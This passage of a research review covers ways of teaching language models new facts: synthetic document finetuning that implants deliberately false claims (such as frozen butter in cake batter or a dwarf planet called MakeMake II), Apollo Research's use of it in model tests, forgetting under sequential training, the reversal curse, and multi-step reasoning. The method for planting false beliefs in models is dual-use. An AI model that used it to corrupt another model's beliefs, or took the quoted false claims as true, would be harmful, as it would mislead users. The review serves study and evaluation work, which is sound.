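The gain may be smaller for ordinary question-answer pairs than for these chats. The assistant's turns were long and full of supporting detail, and every conversation in a set promoted the same claim. Slocum and colleagues also measured which version of the world a response fitted, whereas most question-answer tests require an exact name or number.

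The result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that question-answer pairs worked better than articles. Their articles covered many facts in little text, while SDF devotes millions of tokens to a single claim and its implications. Documents seem to need that scale to work as well as question-answer pairs.

Masked chats, in which the model is trained only on the assistant's turns, can also be enough to make a strong model adopt false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained the GPT-4.1 family on chats because OpenAI's service doesn't accept plain documents, and the full GPT-4.1 adopted the claims especially strongly. This example assumes that the service masked the other turns, as is usual.

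### Facts recalled on request but ignored in tasks

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, adapted the method in 2026. Its researchers mainly trained gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI. They used about 9,600 documents per run, averaging 2,100 tokens each. The total of about 20.5 million tokens was close to that of Slocum and colleagues.

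They kept this total fixed and compared 1, 3, 5 and 7 epochs. At 3 epochs, the model would train on about 3,200 documents three times each, and at 7 epochs on about 1,400 documents seven times each. In several experiments, 3 epochs gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour, so moderate repetition helped more than additional distinct documents. The best number of epochs varied between experiments and may depend on document length, as these documents were about four times as long as those of Slocum and colleagues.

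Apollo's main difficulty was that a model could give the new information when asked but then fail to use it in a task. The researchers attributed this to the model not recalling the information in the new setting. To make it more prominent, they removed the tag at the start of each training document and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues had added both to stop models from mentioning a claim too often, so settings that suit one purpose can leave a fact too prominent or not prominent enough for another.

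Making the documents resemble the task also helped. For a programming task, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive code might have no effect. Documents link the fact to the task more directly if they describe the error handling that regulators require when a developer reorganises a TypeScript program.

The most effective change was to place the test prompts before the training documents. This improved recall in some models, but others began to write text that resembled web documents and became much worse at chatting. Apollo largely abandoned the technique. The technique also weakens the test, because a model that passes may still be unable to apply the fact in a setting it has not trained on.

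Large synthetic sets can also contain hidden repetition. At one point, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in Apollo's documents. To reduce this repetition, the researchers supplied random names and used generation prompts that listed things to avoid.

### Damage to other abilities

Training on documents made some models worse at ending their answers. An answer would begin normally, then continue into random tokens or text that looked like another document. This happened in 2–10% of gpt-oss-120b's outputs but almost never in Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers suspected that the training made gpt-oss less likely to produce the token that ends a response. Adding that token to the end of the documents was not enough to fix the problem.

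Apollo's researchers had not been tracking general abilities, but after a reader's question they ran two benchmarks on some of the models. Scores fell on both IFEval, which tests instruction following, and MMLU-Pro, which consists of difficult academic questions.

The order of training may explain part of this loss, since SDF usually trains a model on the documents after it has learned to chat. Another team reported better results after training Nemotron 3 120B, an open model from Nvidia, on general text, then on the synthetic documents, and finally on instructions. The model acted on the new information and matched the abilities of a version trained without the synthetic documents. DKL, the IBM method described earlier, similarly teaches the documents to a base model first.

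Ordinary benchmarks can also miss damage. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, SDF on single claims left Qwen3-8B's scores on academic questions and arithmetic within noise of the original model's. But it weakened the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, measured by asking the model whether things were real or fictional and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. Training one model on documents about many claims, with each document's claim stated in the prompt, preserved most of that ability.

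### Neighbouring beliefs

If a model accepts a false claim, it should also update its beliefs about what follows from that claim, but not about other facts. Another researcher tested this with probes on two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The test used three egregiously false claims from Wang and colleagues' original work on SDF: that bakers should use methods such as putting frozen butter in cake batter, that astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024, and that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is.

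For each claim, the researcher wrote 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true, 20 that denied those statements and 20 unrelated ones. One of the first 20 for the planet claim was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. The probe turned the model's internal activity into a probability that each statement was true. The table gives the average probability before and after SDF.

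| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Its consequences | Denials of the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cake baking | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
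| Mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The claims themselves always became more probable. Their consequences also became more probable in all three runs with the smaller model, but clearly so in only one with the larger model. The probabilities of unrelated statements also changed in the smaller model, but mostly stayed the same in the larger one. Some of the smaller model's apparent success at drawing consequences may therefore come from a less precise change to its beliefs.

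The probe is an imperfect measure of belief. It gave the invented planet a probability of 0.85 or more before either model had been trained on any documents about it. The researcher trained the probe on statements about Spanish and English translations, so it may respond to how ordinary a statement sounds when the subject is unfamiliar.

SDF also made it harder for the probe to separate plainly true statements from plainly false ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between their average probabilities fell from 0.88 to 0.78 after the cake documents, 0.73 after the planet documents and 0.67 after the mathematics documents. It stayed at 0.88 after training on conversations about air travel and was 0.89 after training on truthful chats with an assistant.

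Training on genuine mathematics problems also lowered the gap, to 0.75, almost as much as the false documents did on average. A change of subject or style could therefore explain much of the damage, even though that comparison seems to implicate the false content. No comparison set consisted of synthetic documents about a true claim, which would have isolated the effect of falsehood.

Statements with probabilities near 0 or 1 also moved more than those near the middle, generally towards the middle. Random measurement errors can produce this pattern, though the unrelated statements did not show it. A large shift can still leave a claim short of acceptance, so the pattern need not conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that implausible claims are harder to implant. In the larger model, the cake claim's probability rose by 0.38 from 0.09, but the probe still rated the claim slightly more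 likely to be false than true.

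## Whether early facts survive when later ones are added

In most SDF experiments, researchers trained a model once and tested it immediately. But a developer who keeps a model up to date has to train it again whenever something changes, and each round can damage what the model learned in earlier ones. In July 2026, O'Neill and colleagues measured this damage by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another.

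Each fact was trained into its own LoRA adapter of rank 16 for 192 updates, with one example per update. The adapter was then merged into the model's weights, and a new one was started for the next fact.

The sequence used the same two kinds of training data as the single-fact comparison. The repeated statement appeared about 96 times in each of its two formats, and each of the 24 varied examples appeared eight times. Some varied examples contrasted the fact with what people would normally expect. For instance, one about Zorvathine might mention that ordinary metals melt when heated.

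The test questions covered the first four levels in the Zorvathine table: recall, paraphrase, application and composition (the paper's term for multi-step inference). The scores below use strict grading.

### What was left after twenty facts

After the twentieth fact was added, the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46% of the questions about the first 19 facts, compared with 1% for the model trained on repeated statements. The repeated-statement model had learned the facts at first, correctly answering 65% of the questions about each one before any later training. In a replication on a second set of facts, the final scores were 36.8% for varied examples and 2.9% for repeated statements.

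With repeated statements as training data, most of the forgetting happened early. In one set of runs, accuracy on earlier facts had fallen to 2% after five facts were added. Strict and lenient scores for the retained facts differed by at most two points, so there was little sign of a stage when the model could still recite a fact but no longer use it.

The 1% accuracy on earlier facts is partly due to general damage to the model. Before training, Qwen scored about 80% on the researchers' general tests. After it was taught twenty facts by repetition, it scored between 3% and 37%. When O'Neill and colleagues cut the training to 24 updates per fact, it still scored 54% on the general tests, but its accuracy on earlier facts was only 6%, so general damage can't explain all of the forgetting.

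Neutral facts, such as which basin gave a mineral its name, did 12.3 points worse than facts that contradict common knowledge, like the one about Zorvathine. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that later facts interfere less with unusual ones, which would fit the finding that new facts do more harm when their subjects resemble those of old ones. But the two groups of facts were tested with different questions, which may not have been equally hard.

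### The later training does the damage

In the main experiment, the early and late facts always came in the same format, so the result could mean either that varied examples make a fact more durable or that they do less harm to facts learned earlier. To distinguish these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one of 24 new facts in either format, then ten more facts in either format. They counted only the questions that the model answered correctly right after learning the fact, in both formats. The table shows the share it could still answer after learning the ten later facts.

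| Format of the early fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The format of the later facts made a difference of 37.6 points, while the format of the early fact made no clear difference. To protect an important fact, a developer therefore has to vary the later training examples too, not just the examples about that fact.

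However, varied examples may do less harm to early facts only because they change the weights less than repetition does, as they did in the single-fact comparison. Repetition also weakened the model in general. Even with the early fact in the prompt, the model's accuracy was 45.5 points lower after repeated statements than after varied examples.

### Erased or hard to reach

To find out whether the forgotten facts had left the weights, O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to each trained statement, s:

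`R = (log p_later(s) − log p_before(s)) / (log p_after(s) − log p_before(s))`

Here p_before is the statement's probability before the model learned the fact, p_after is its probability just afterwards, and p_later is its probability once the model has learned the other facts. R is 1 if the whole increase remains and 0 if the probability has fallen back to p_before.

For facts on which the model now failed every question, the median R was 0.69 after training on repeated statements and 0.79 after training on varied examples. Part of this does not reflect memory of the facts, because training on invented facts also raised the probability of similar statements the model had never seen. Correcting for this lowered the medians to 0.57 and 0.67. The model still retained much of what it had learned about these facts, but the questions no longer elicited it.

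After training on repeated statements, 69% of the wrong answers about forgotten facts contained material from a fact the model had learned later. After training on varied examples, 1% did, but this figure comes from only three completely forgotten facts.

The measure covers only the trained sentence. A model could keep that sentence but lose every link between it and the questions that need it, which for a user is no better than erasure. For the developer it may be worse, because retraining one forgotten fact used the maximum number of updates allowed, whereas a fact the model had never seen took eight. If the old fact had only faded, relearning it should have been quicker. O'Neill and colleagues think the retraining had to displace newer facts that the model had learned to give in answer to the old fact's questions, though they had too few forgotten facts to be sure.

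Putting the statement back in the prompt did work. A model taught twenty facts with varied examples then answered 77% of the application and composition questions about them. This shows that the stored copy didn't interfere, but it doesn't prove that the model drew on that copy, because a model that had never learned the fact could use the prompt just as well.

### Limiting how far the model moves

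O'Neill and colleagues tried several ways to protect the earlier facts, including context distillation. In this method, a teacher copy of the model has the new fact in its prompt, and the model in training learns to give the same next-token probabilities without that fact in its prompt. In one version, the teacher was the current model, including everything it had already learned. In another, it was always the original Qwen.

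They also trained on repeated statements with a penalty like the one in the self-distillation experiment, again weighted by λ. This penalty keeps the model's predictions close to what they were before training on the new fact.

| Method | Accuracy on earlier facts after 20 | Change in general test score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements, no penalty | 1% | −66 points |
| Repeated statements, λ = 0.5 | 25% | −19 points |
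| Repeated statements, λ = 1 | 36% | −5 points |
| Varied examples, best setting | 53% | −16 points |
| Distillation, current model as teacher | 21% | −31 points |
| Distillation, original model as teacher | 54% | +2 points |

When the current model was the teacher, each round copied the errors of the one before. The final model produced so much looping text that leaving out unfinished answers raises its score from 21% to 34%. Using the original model as the teacher gave every round the same reference. This preserved the model's general abilities, but it still lost nearly half of what it had learned about the earlier facts.

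The penalty helped, but it also somewhat reduced how well the model learned each fact. With λ at 1, the model answered 49% of the questions about a fact correctly just after training on it.

The researchers tried a more targeted method, in which they calculated which part of each update would harm the earlier facts and removed it. This improved retention by 1.4 points, no better than removing a random part of the same size. The calculation predicted the immediate effect of an update well, but not what the model would have forgotten by the end of the sequence.

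### Replaying old facts

Unlike the methods in the table, replay shows the model its old facts again, by mixing examples from earlier rounds into later ones. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer it. In the paper's simplified one-layer model, regularization, which penalizes changes to the model, affects only how fast training reaches its end point, while replay changes the end point, and even a small share of old data helps.

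*In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a model on six sets of 500 facts in sequence. The model kept 19.3% of its recall of the first set without replay, and 84.8% when half of the material in each later round came from earlier sets. Across all 3,000 facts, average recall was only 31.0% with replay and 12.6% without, compared with 61.2% when the same model trained on all the facts at once. Each old sentence was also repeated less often as the number of facts grew, from about twelve times in the second round to about twice in the sixth.

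Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, found that training on other text could protect old facts better than a small amount of replay, which means training on the old facts again. They trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it answered every training question correctly, then trained it on a second dataset and asked the first questions again. One set of facts consisted of pairs of random eight-character strings, and the others came from the trivia collections PopQA and TriviaQA.

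| First set | After chat, code or mathematics | After other facts | After other facts mixed with general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 38.9% | 13.5% | 27.8% |
| PopQA | 58.4% | 47.0% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA | 57.9% | 39.8% | 90.6% |

Training on other facts in the second round did more harm to the early facts than training on chats, code or mathematics. For the trivia questions, mixing in twice as much general text as new facts during that round prevented most of the loss. For the random strings, Chen and colleagues got the best result, 53.2%, by also mixing random words into the first round. Replaying 10% of the old strings gave 41.6%, but this comparison is biased towards the mixtures, which added far more text than the replay did.

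Replay also helped with facts it did not include. Replaying a tenth of the strings raised accuracy by 28 points, although it could directly restore only a tenth of them. Chen and colleagues saw a larger effect when the second round contained no facts, where replaying 10% raised accuracy from 40.1% to 83.9%. They conclude that many associations were still in the weights but the models could not retrieve them, as O'Neill and colleagues also found. *MedKIT* (2026), which taught models medical updates in batches, argues instead that practising one fact does not help with an unrelated one.

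How much these remedies help depends on the model. Given the same training, Mistral-7B kept about 83% of both trivia sets without any mixing, so the mixture had little left to improve, and it slightly lowered the TriviaQA score.

A developer who no longer has the old examples could have the model generate replacements. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had models generate text without a prompt, then penalized changes in their predictions on that text. This almost eliminated the loss of earlier abilities, except in small models with little spare capacity. The approach is less promising for injected facts, because a model writing freely will seldom mention a subject such as Zorvathine. The method in *Cortex* (2026) avoids this problem by storing the old questions and regenerating only the answers. After 25 later edits, accuracy on the first 25 facts was 96–98%.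 This result can't be attributed to replay alone, because the method also keeps the addition for each fact separate and frozen instead of merging it into the weights.

### From single facts to real updates

Developers would more often collect a month's changes and train on them together than teach twenty facts one at a time. The facts can then interfere with one another within a single run, instead of later ones overwriting earlier ones. When O'Neill and colleagues taught 100 or 200 facts with a single LoRA adapter, the model answered 62–72% of the questions correctly. With the original model as teacher, training on 200 facts changed the general test score by −3 to +1 points.

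But the next month's batch brings the problem back, as the experiments with sets of 500 and 2,000 facts show. O'Neill and colleagues had little success with a method close to the obvious fix, which is to train a fresh copy of the original model on the full list each time. They taught Qwen 100 facts with varied examples, and after every twenty they distilled all the facts so far into a fresh copy and continued from there. After the hundredth fact, accuracy on earlier facts was 25%, compared with 28% without this step, though the general test score was 12 points higher with it. Accuracy had already fallen to 41% five facts after the first distillation. The researchers can't explain why relearning everything helped so little.

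With varied examples, accuracy in the longer run levelled off at 25–28% instead of falling to zero.

Varied examples also preserved earlier facts better than repeated statements under full fine-tuning. In another run of 100 facts, accuracy on earlier facts was 33.0–37.7% with varied examples and 8.6–11.7% with repeated statements, across LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on repeated statements lowered the general test score by 73.5 points, compared with 34.2 for LoRA, but the two used different learning rates. The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen only on facts it had just learned, so it remains unknown whether a larger model would forget less.

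Some newer methods keep the updates out of the shared weights. *EngramEdit* (2026) writes them into a separate memory inside the model, which could still recall them under different wordings through 5,000 edits. In the medical tests in *MedKIT*, retrieval was stable, but methods that changed the weights either lost earlier batches or did not integrate the new facts well.

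## Recalling an injected fact versus reasoning with it

A fact that survives later training is still of little use if the model can only recite it. In the Gemini experiments, scores on reasoning tests stayed low in every training format, and Apollo's models could state a fact from synthetic documents but fail to use it in a task. Models can fail even at simple inferences, such as getting from "A is B" to "B is A".

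### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues, in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. When the description always came before the name, the model correctly answered 96.7% of questions that gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of those that gave the name and asked for the description. When the name came first, the model also failed in the reverse direction, and giving it the description did not make the correct name more probable than a random one.

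More paraphrases, a larger dataset and different training settings did not help models reverse facts learned by fine-tuning. Adding other facts in both orders, to teach the models that such sentences are reversible, did not help either. But models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

The training loss explains much of this. On the sentence about Hawthorne, it rewards the model for predicting his name after the description, but not the description after his name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the same explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) ruled out the alternative that models don't understand inverse relations, and found that training on both orders largely removes the failure.

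Most remedies therefore supply the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, added rephrasings and reversals of the training sentences, written by a language model. Without these additions, Gemini 1.5 Flash almost never picked the right celebrity from four names. It did worse than chance because it tended to pick names that had followed descriptions in training. Adding the new sentences made it do nearly as well as a model with all the training sentences in its prompt, but the fine-tuned model didn't have to reverse anything itself because the reversals were in its training data.

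Lampinen and colleagues found some reversal without this help when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which would give it another way to infer that eagles are birds.

Another remedy hides part of a fact in the prompt and trains the model to write out the whole sentence. When the name is hidden, the model has to predict it from the description. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that Gemma 3 4B correctly answered 45% of reverse questions about invented celebrities after this training, compared with 0% when training never hid the name. The model's internal activity for the two directions remained far apart, as if it had stored two separate facts. That analysis used only 20 facts and could have missed a complicated link between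 the two directions.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, came closest to getting a reversal without training on one. They taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama about 100 invented couples, using three kinds of example:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

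The model then correctly answered about half of the questions like "Who is Bob's wife?", but almost none when it was trained only on who each woman's husband was. The second example never mentions Bob, but a model that fills in his name internally is in effect being trained on the reversed fact. The method is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers but about 10% when they were three tokens long, and the model sometimes named Bob as his own wife.

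Writing each fact in both orders is safer. If users might ask which metal melts in the cold, some training examples should describe that behaviour before naming Zorvathine.

### News with consequences

A developer can list the reversals of a fact in advance, but not all its consequences. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 hypothetical news items about mathematics, programming, discoveries, records and events, with five multiple-choice questions about each. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. The correct answer to a question about the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. A model could repeat the definition and still choose 12, the ordinary product.

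They tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest struggled even when the news was in the prompt. The other four did well when it was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone.

Park and colleagues then had each model write its own training data with the news in its prompt. They tried paraphrases, implications, and questions and answers. In the question-and-answer method, which they call Self-QA, the model wrote questions about the news and then answered each one in a separate conversation that included the news. They left the news out of the training examples.

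Self-QA worked best. In mathematics and programming, the larger models trained with it scored almost as well as they did with the news in the prompt. Training on paraphrases helped the 14-billion-parameter model only a little. In a further test, each model was trained on Self-QA data generated by each of the others. Good results required both a capable enough model and good enough data, though a strong model trained on a weak model's data could outperform the weak model.

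With Self-QA, the model does much of the reasoning while writing the training data, with the news in its context, rather than during the test. Training then stores the results. A few worked examples of addiplication may teach the model a procedure it can apply to new numbers. The consequences of a political event have less in common, so training on questions about some of them may not help with the rest. This could explain why mathematics and programming benefited most, though the experiment didn't test it.

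Some questions also require little reasoning. After news that an astrophysicist has detected an alien signal in Morse code, one question asks whether we are alone in the universe. The correct option mentions Morse code signals, so a model could choose it just by recognising those words.

The models also learned almost nothing from the answers when the training conversations stated the news before the question. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. As in the translation and JSON tasks, the model can already predict the answer from the earlier text. They warn that the same problem could arise with textbooks and scientific papers, which usually define a term before using it. Splitting documents into separate sentences might reduce the problem. Lampinen and colleagues found that splitting often improved fine-tuning, though it made plain fine-tuning worse on one dataset.

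Fine-tuning could also make a model worse at using the news in its prompt. Longer training often reversed this, but the problem is a risk for developers who plan to combine fine-tuning with retrieval.

### Two facts that the model has to combine

Questions that require two facts are a stricter test, but only if the training data doesn't already combine them. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-option questions about events of 2024. Mistral-7B scored 27.6% before training, 32.0% after training on the articles, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after training on questions. The training and test questions came from the same 200-token passages, so a training question could already require the same combination of facts as a test question. The 81.3% score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned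 to combine facts.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained models only on the separate facts, which came from a biomedical and an academic database. The original models could answer only about 4–6% of questions about these facts. One training question is which gene or protein the embryo expresses (IGFBP3), and another is which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question is which drug targets the genes or proteins that the embryo expresses. To answer it, the model has to link the embryo to IGFBP3 and then IGFBP3 to mecasermin.

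They call the difference between recall and use the Knowing–Using Gap and measure it in two ways:

`ΔA = A_mem − A_gen`

`ΔT = T_gen − T_mem`

A_mem is the accuracy on the trained facts at the end of training, and A_gen is the accuracy on the questions that combine those facts. T_mem is the epoch at which the model has memorized the facts, and T_gen is the first of ten consecutive epochs in which it correctly answers the question that combines them.

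In one experiment, a separate copy of the model was trained on the facts behind each two-step question. With LoRA, four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters memorized the facts after about 10 epochs. When they learned to combine the facts, it was around epoch 16. After 30 epochs, they recalled every fact but answered only 30–33% of the questions correctly. With full fine-tuning, the models memorized the facts in two or three epochs, and the final score rose to about 60% for the Qwen models but not for the Llama models.

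The measured delay of about six epochs is probably too short, because it leaves out every run that never succeeded. It also leaves out late successes. Each run lasted 30 epochs and had to stay correct for ten of them, so a success after epoch 21 could not count.

The gap was wider when the models learned 1,000 facts at once, as a real update might require. Six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters recalled about 99% of the biomedical facts but answered only 8–18% of the two-step questions. They scored 77–87% on questions about what two things have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. The model can answer such a question by repeating an answer it has learned for each drug.

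### Moving a fact between layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal state for every token. To answer a two-step question directly, the model has to find IGFBP3 early enough for later layers to look up the drug. Dai and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning stores new facts in early or late layers, which is enough for direct recall, but that the facts don't reach the middle layers responsible for multi-step reasoning.

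They tested this with self-patching, which moves a state within the same model:

1. Give the fine-tuned model a two-step question and save its state at the word "embryo" after one layer, the source.
2. Run the same question again, but replace the state at "embryo" in another layer, the target, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers process the changed state and produce an answer.
4. Check whether the answer is now correct, then repeat with every other pair of layers.

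Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and therefore 1,296 pairs of source and target layers. In 36 of them, the source and target are the same layer, so nothing changes. A question counts as repaired if any pair gives the right answer.

The table gives the results for the 1,000 biomedical facts. For the "written steps" column, the researchers prompted the model to reason in two steps before answering. For the "unrelated state" column, they inserted a state from a different question.

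| Model | Trained facts | Two-step questions | With written steps | With an unrelated state | With self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The best source layers were near the beginning or end of the network, and the best target layers were in the middle. Dai and colleagues also followed individual questions through training. Moving states rarely helped before the model memorized the facts. Around the time of memorization, some moves began to correct the answer, and more of them worked as training continued. In successful runs, the model eventually answered correctly without any move. In the others, progress stopped earlier. The researchers think this is because the loss is close to zero once the model has memorized the facts,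 which leaves little to drive further changes.

### What patching can and cannot prove

Self-patching adds no outside information, so a repaired answer is good evidence that the fine-tuned model contained something useful it wasn't using. The researchers linked this to the injected fact by taking the state at "embryo" from the simple training question and moving it into the two-step question. Mostly the same pairs of layers worked, so the useful state had already formed when the model was only recalling the fact.

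The size of the repair is less certain, because self-patching counts as a success if any one of hundreds of pairs works, which leaves room for lucky answers. Inserting unrelated states raised accuracy by about 7 points, even though the researchers tried far fewer pairs, putting each state only into the layer it came from. A fairer control would try unrelated states in every pair.

Patching also doesn't prove that the ordinary failure happens because a fact is in the wrong layer. Moving a late state to an earlier layer sends it through some layers twice, so the extra processing might be what repairs the answer. Moving states from early to middle layers also helped, even though this skips layers, so extra processing can't explain everything. The researchers moved states only at the name of the starting entity, and at least 45% of the questions in the table stayed wrong whichever pair of layers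 they tried. The remaining failures may come from states at other words or from facts that the model never stored in a usable form.

Self-patching is also impractical, because choosing the right pair requires knowing the answer. Asking the model to write out its steps doesn't require this, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it came within about 11 points of self-patching. The model can write "IGFBP3" first and then answer a question much like the one it trained on. The same prompt sharply lowered scores on questions about what two things have in common, though the researchers also marked any answer without the requested label as wrong.

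To turn their hypothesis into a training method, Dai and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls a middle layer towards a later one:

`L = L_answer + λ ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²`

Here h_mid is the state at the entity's name halfway through the network, and h_late, the fixed target, is the state three-quarters of the way through. The model still trains only on single facts.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added term (λ = 1) |
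|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

The method improved accuracy on two-step questions in all 12 paired runs and barely affected recall. However, the models still failed to answer more than 80% of those questions, and on Qwen2.5-3B, prompting the model to write out its steps worked better without any change to the training.

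The gain may not come from moving facts out of late layers. In trial runs on Qwen2.5-3B, making a middle layer more like an earlier one raised accuracy from 10.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 15.9%. This could fit the finding that early states are also useful, or making distant layers more alike may help for some other reason.

### Learning from a copy that can see the document

Distillation takes advantage of the fact that models reason better with a document in the prompt. O'Neill and colleagues used it to protect earlier facts. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, used it to teach models the contents of ordinary documents. The model first writes questions and answers about a document. As before, only the teacher, a frozen copy, has the document in its prompt, and the model in training, the student, learns to match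 its probabilities:

`L = (1/N) Σ_i KL(p_teacher(· | c, q, a_<i) || p_student(· | q, a_<i))`

Here c is the document, q is the question, a_<i is the part of the answer before token i, and N is the number of tokens in the answer. KL again measures the difference.

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only the exact next word of the training answer. For a question about cold Zorvathine, the teacher might give high probability to both "melts" and "turns liquid", and very little to "freezes". The student learns from all of these probabilities. Where the document makes no difference to the next word, the teacher and student already give similar probabilities, so training should change the model's style very little. This may explain why Llama-3-8B usually learned better from a copy of itself than from a 70-billion-parameter teacher.

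Kujanpää and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from each of four collections, with about 200 documents in each. They also used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining information from different paragraphs. However, they wrote each training question from a single paragraph. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Questions about | Fine-tuning on answers | Distillation | Retrieval | Distillation and retrieval |
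|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 75.9% | 86.1% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Wikipedia | 89.5% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| New York Times articles | 87.5% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Reddit posts | 69.8% | 79.5% | 78.6% | 77.8% |
| HotpotQA | 68.9% | 73.7% | 79.5% | 82.1% |

On the first four sets, distillation nearly matched retrieval. On HotpotQA, it trailed by 6 points, and by 10 points with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 14 points with a 3-billion-parameter one. Llama could answer 53% of the HotpotQA questions before any training, so the benchmark is a poor test of reasoning with facts that are new to the model.

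Distillation caused less forgetting too. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, Llama's average score was 38.3% before training, 34.0% after distillation and 31.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in general instructions, with a penalty for answering them differently from the original model, raised the distilled model's average to 37.2%.

### Retrieval in 2026

*Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues at Amazon, September 2026) compares keeping a document in the prompt, in the weights, and in the model's stored representations of text. The experiments used Qwen3-8B and five sets of questions about fictional patient records, stories, research papers, company earnings and IT support.

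The stored representations are the keys and values that a model computes for each token in a prompt and uses when processing later tokens. A developer can save them and load them in place of the text. The researchers tested two ways to shrink them. Compaction calculates a smaller set that preserves how the model would attend to the full document. Cartridges are smaller sets learned by distillation. The researchers also used distillation for all the methods that change or add weights.

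The first test was easy for fine-tuning because each set of weights had to hold only one document, and the model always received the right set. Scores are out of 100.

| Where the document is | Average of five sets | Company earnings | IT support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 24.9 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| In the prompt | 73.6 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Compaction, half size | 73.4 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Cartridges, half size | 70.6 | 62.7 | 75.8 |
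| LoRA | 64.5 | 49.0 | 74.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 |

LoRA nearly matched the prompt on IT support, where the model mostly has to find a solution stated in the document. It was 18 points behind on company earnings, where the model has to pick out several numbers and build a formula from them. Part of that gap may come from trouble recalling the numbers, which are hard to teach, rather than from trouble reasoning with them.

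Distillation helped most on the same questions. With LoRA, it scored 49.0 on company earnings, compared with 41.3 for ordinary training on the same answers. Its average advantage across all five sets was about 4 points.

Fine-tuning fell much further behind when the system had to find the right document among hundreds. The researchers retrieved passages for each question and averaged the LoRA weights of the documents they came from. LoRA scored 34.5 on company earnings with one passage and 4.9 with three. More sophisticated ways of merging the weights didn't help. A single LoRA trained on all the documents scored 13.0. Cartridges were the only alternative to match ordinary retrieval with several documents.

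These results look worse for distillation than those of Kujanpää and colleagues, who stored about 200 documents in one LoRA addition and nearly matched retrieval. The number of training questions was similar, roughly 30,000 against 40,000 per collection. But Kujanpää and colleagues used rank 1,024 instead of 64 for that model, and most of their answers were short phrases from a passage. Both differences would favour their method, and no experiment has tested them separately.

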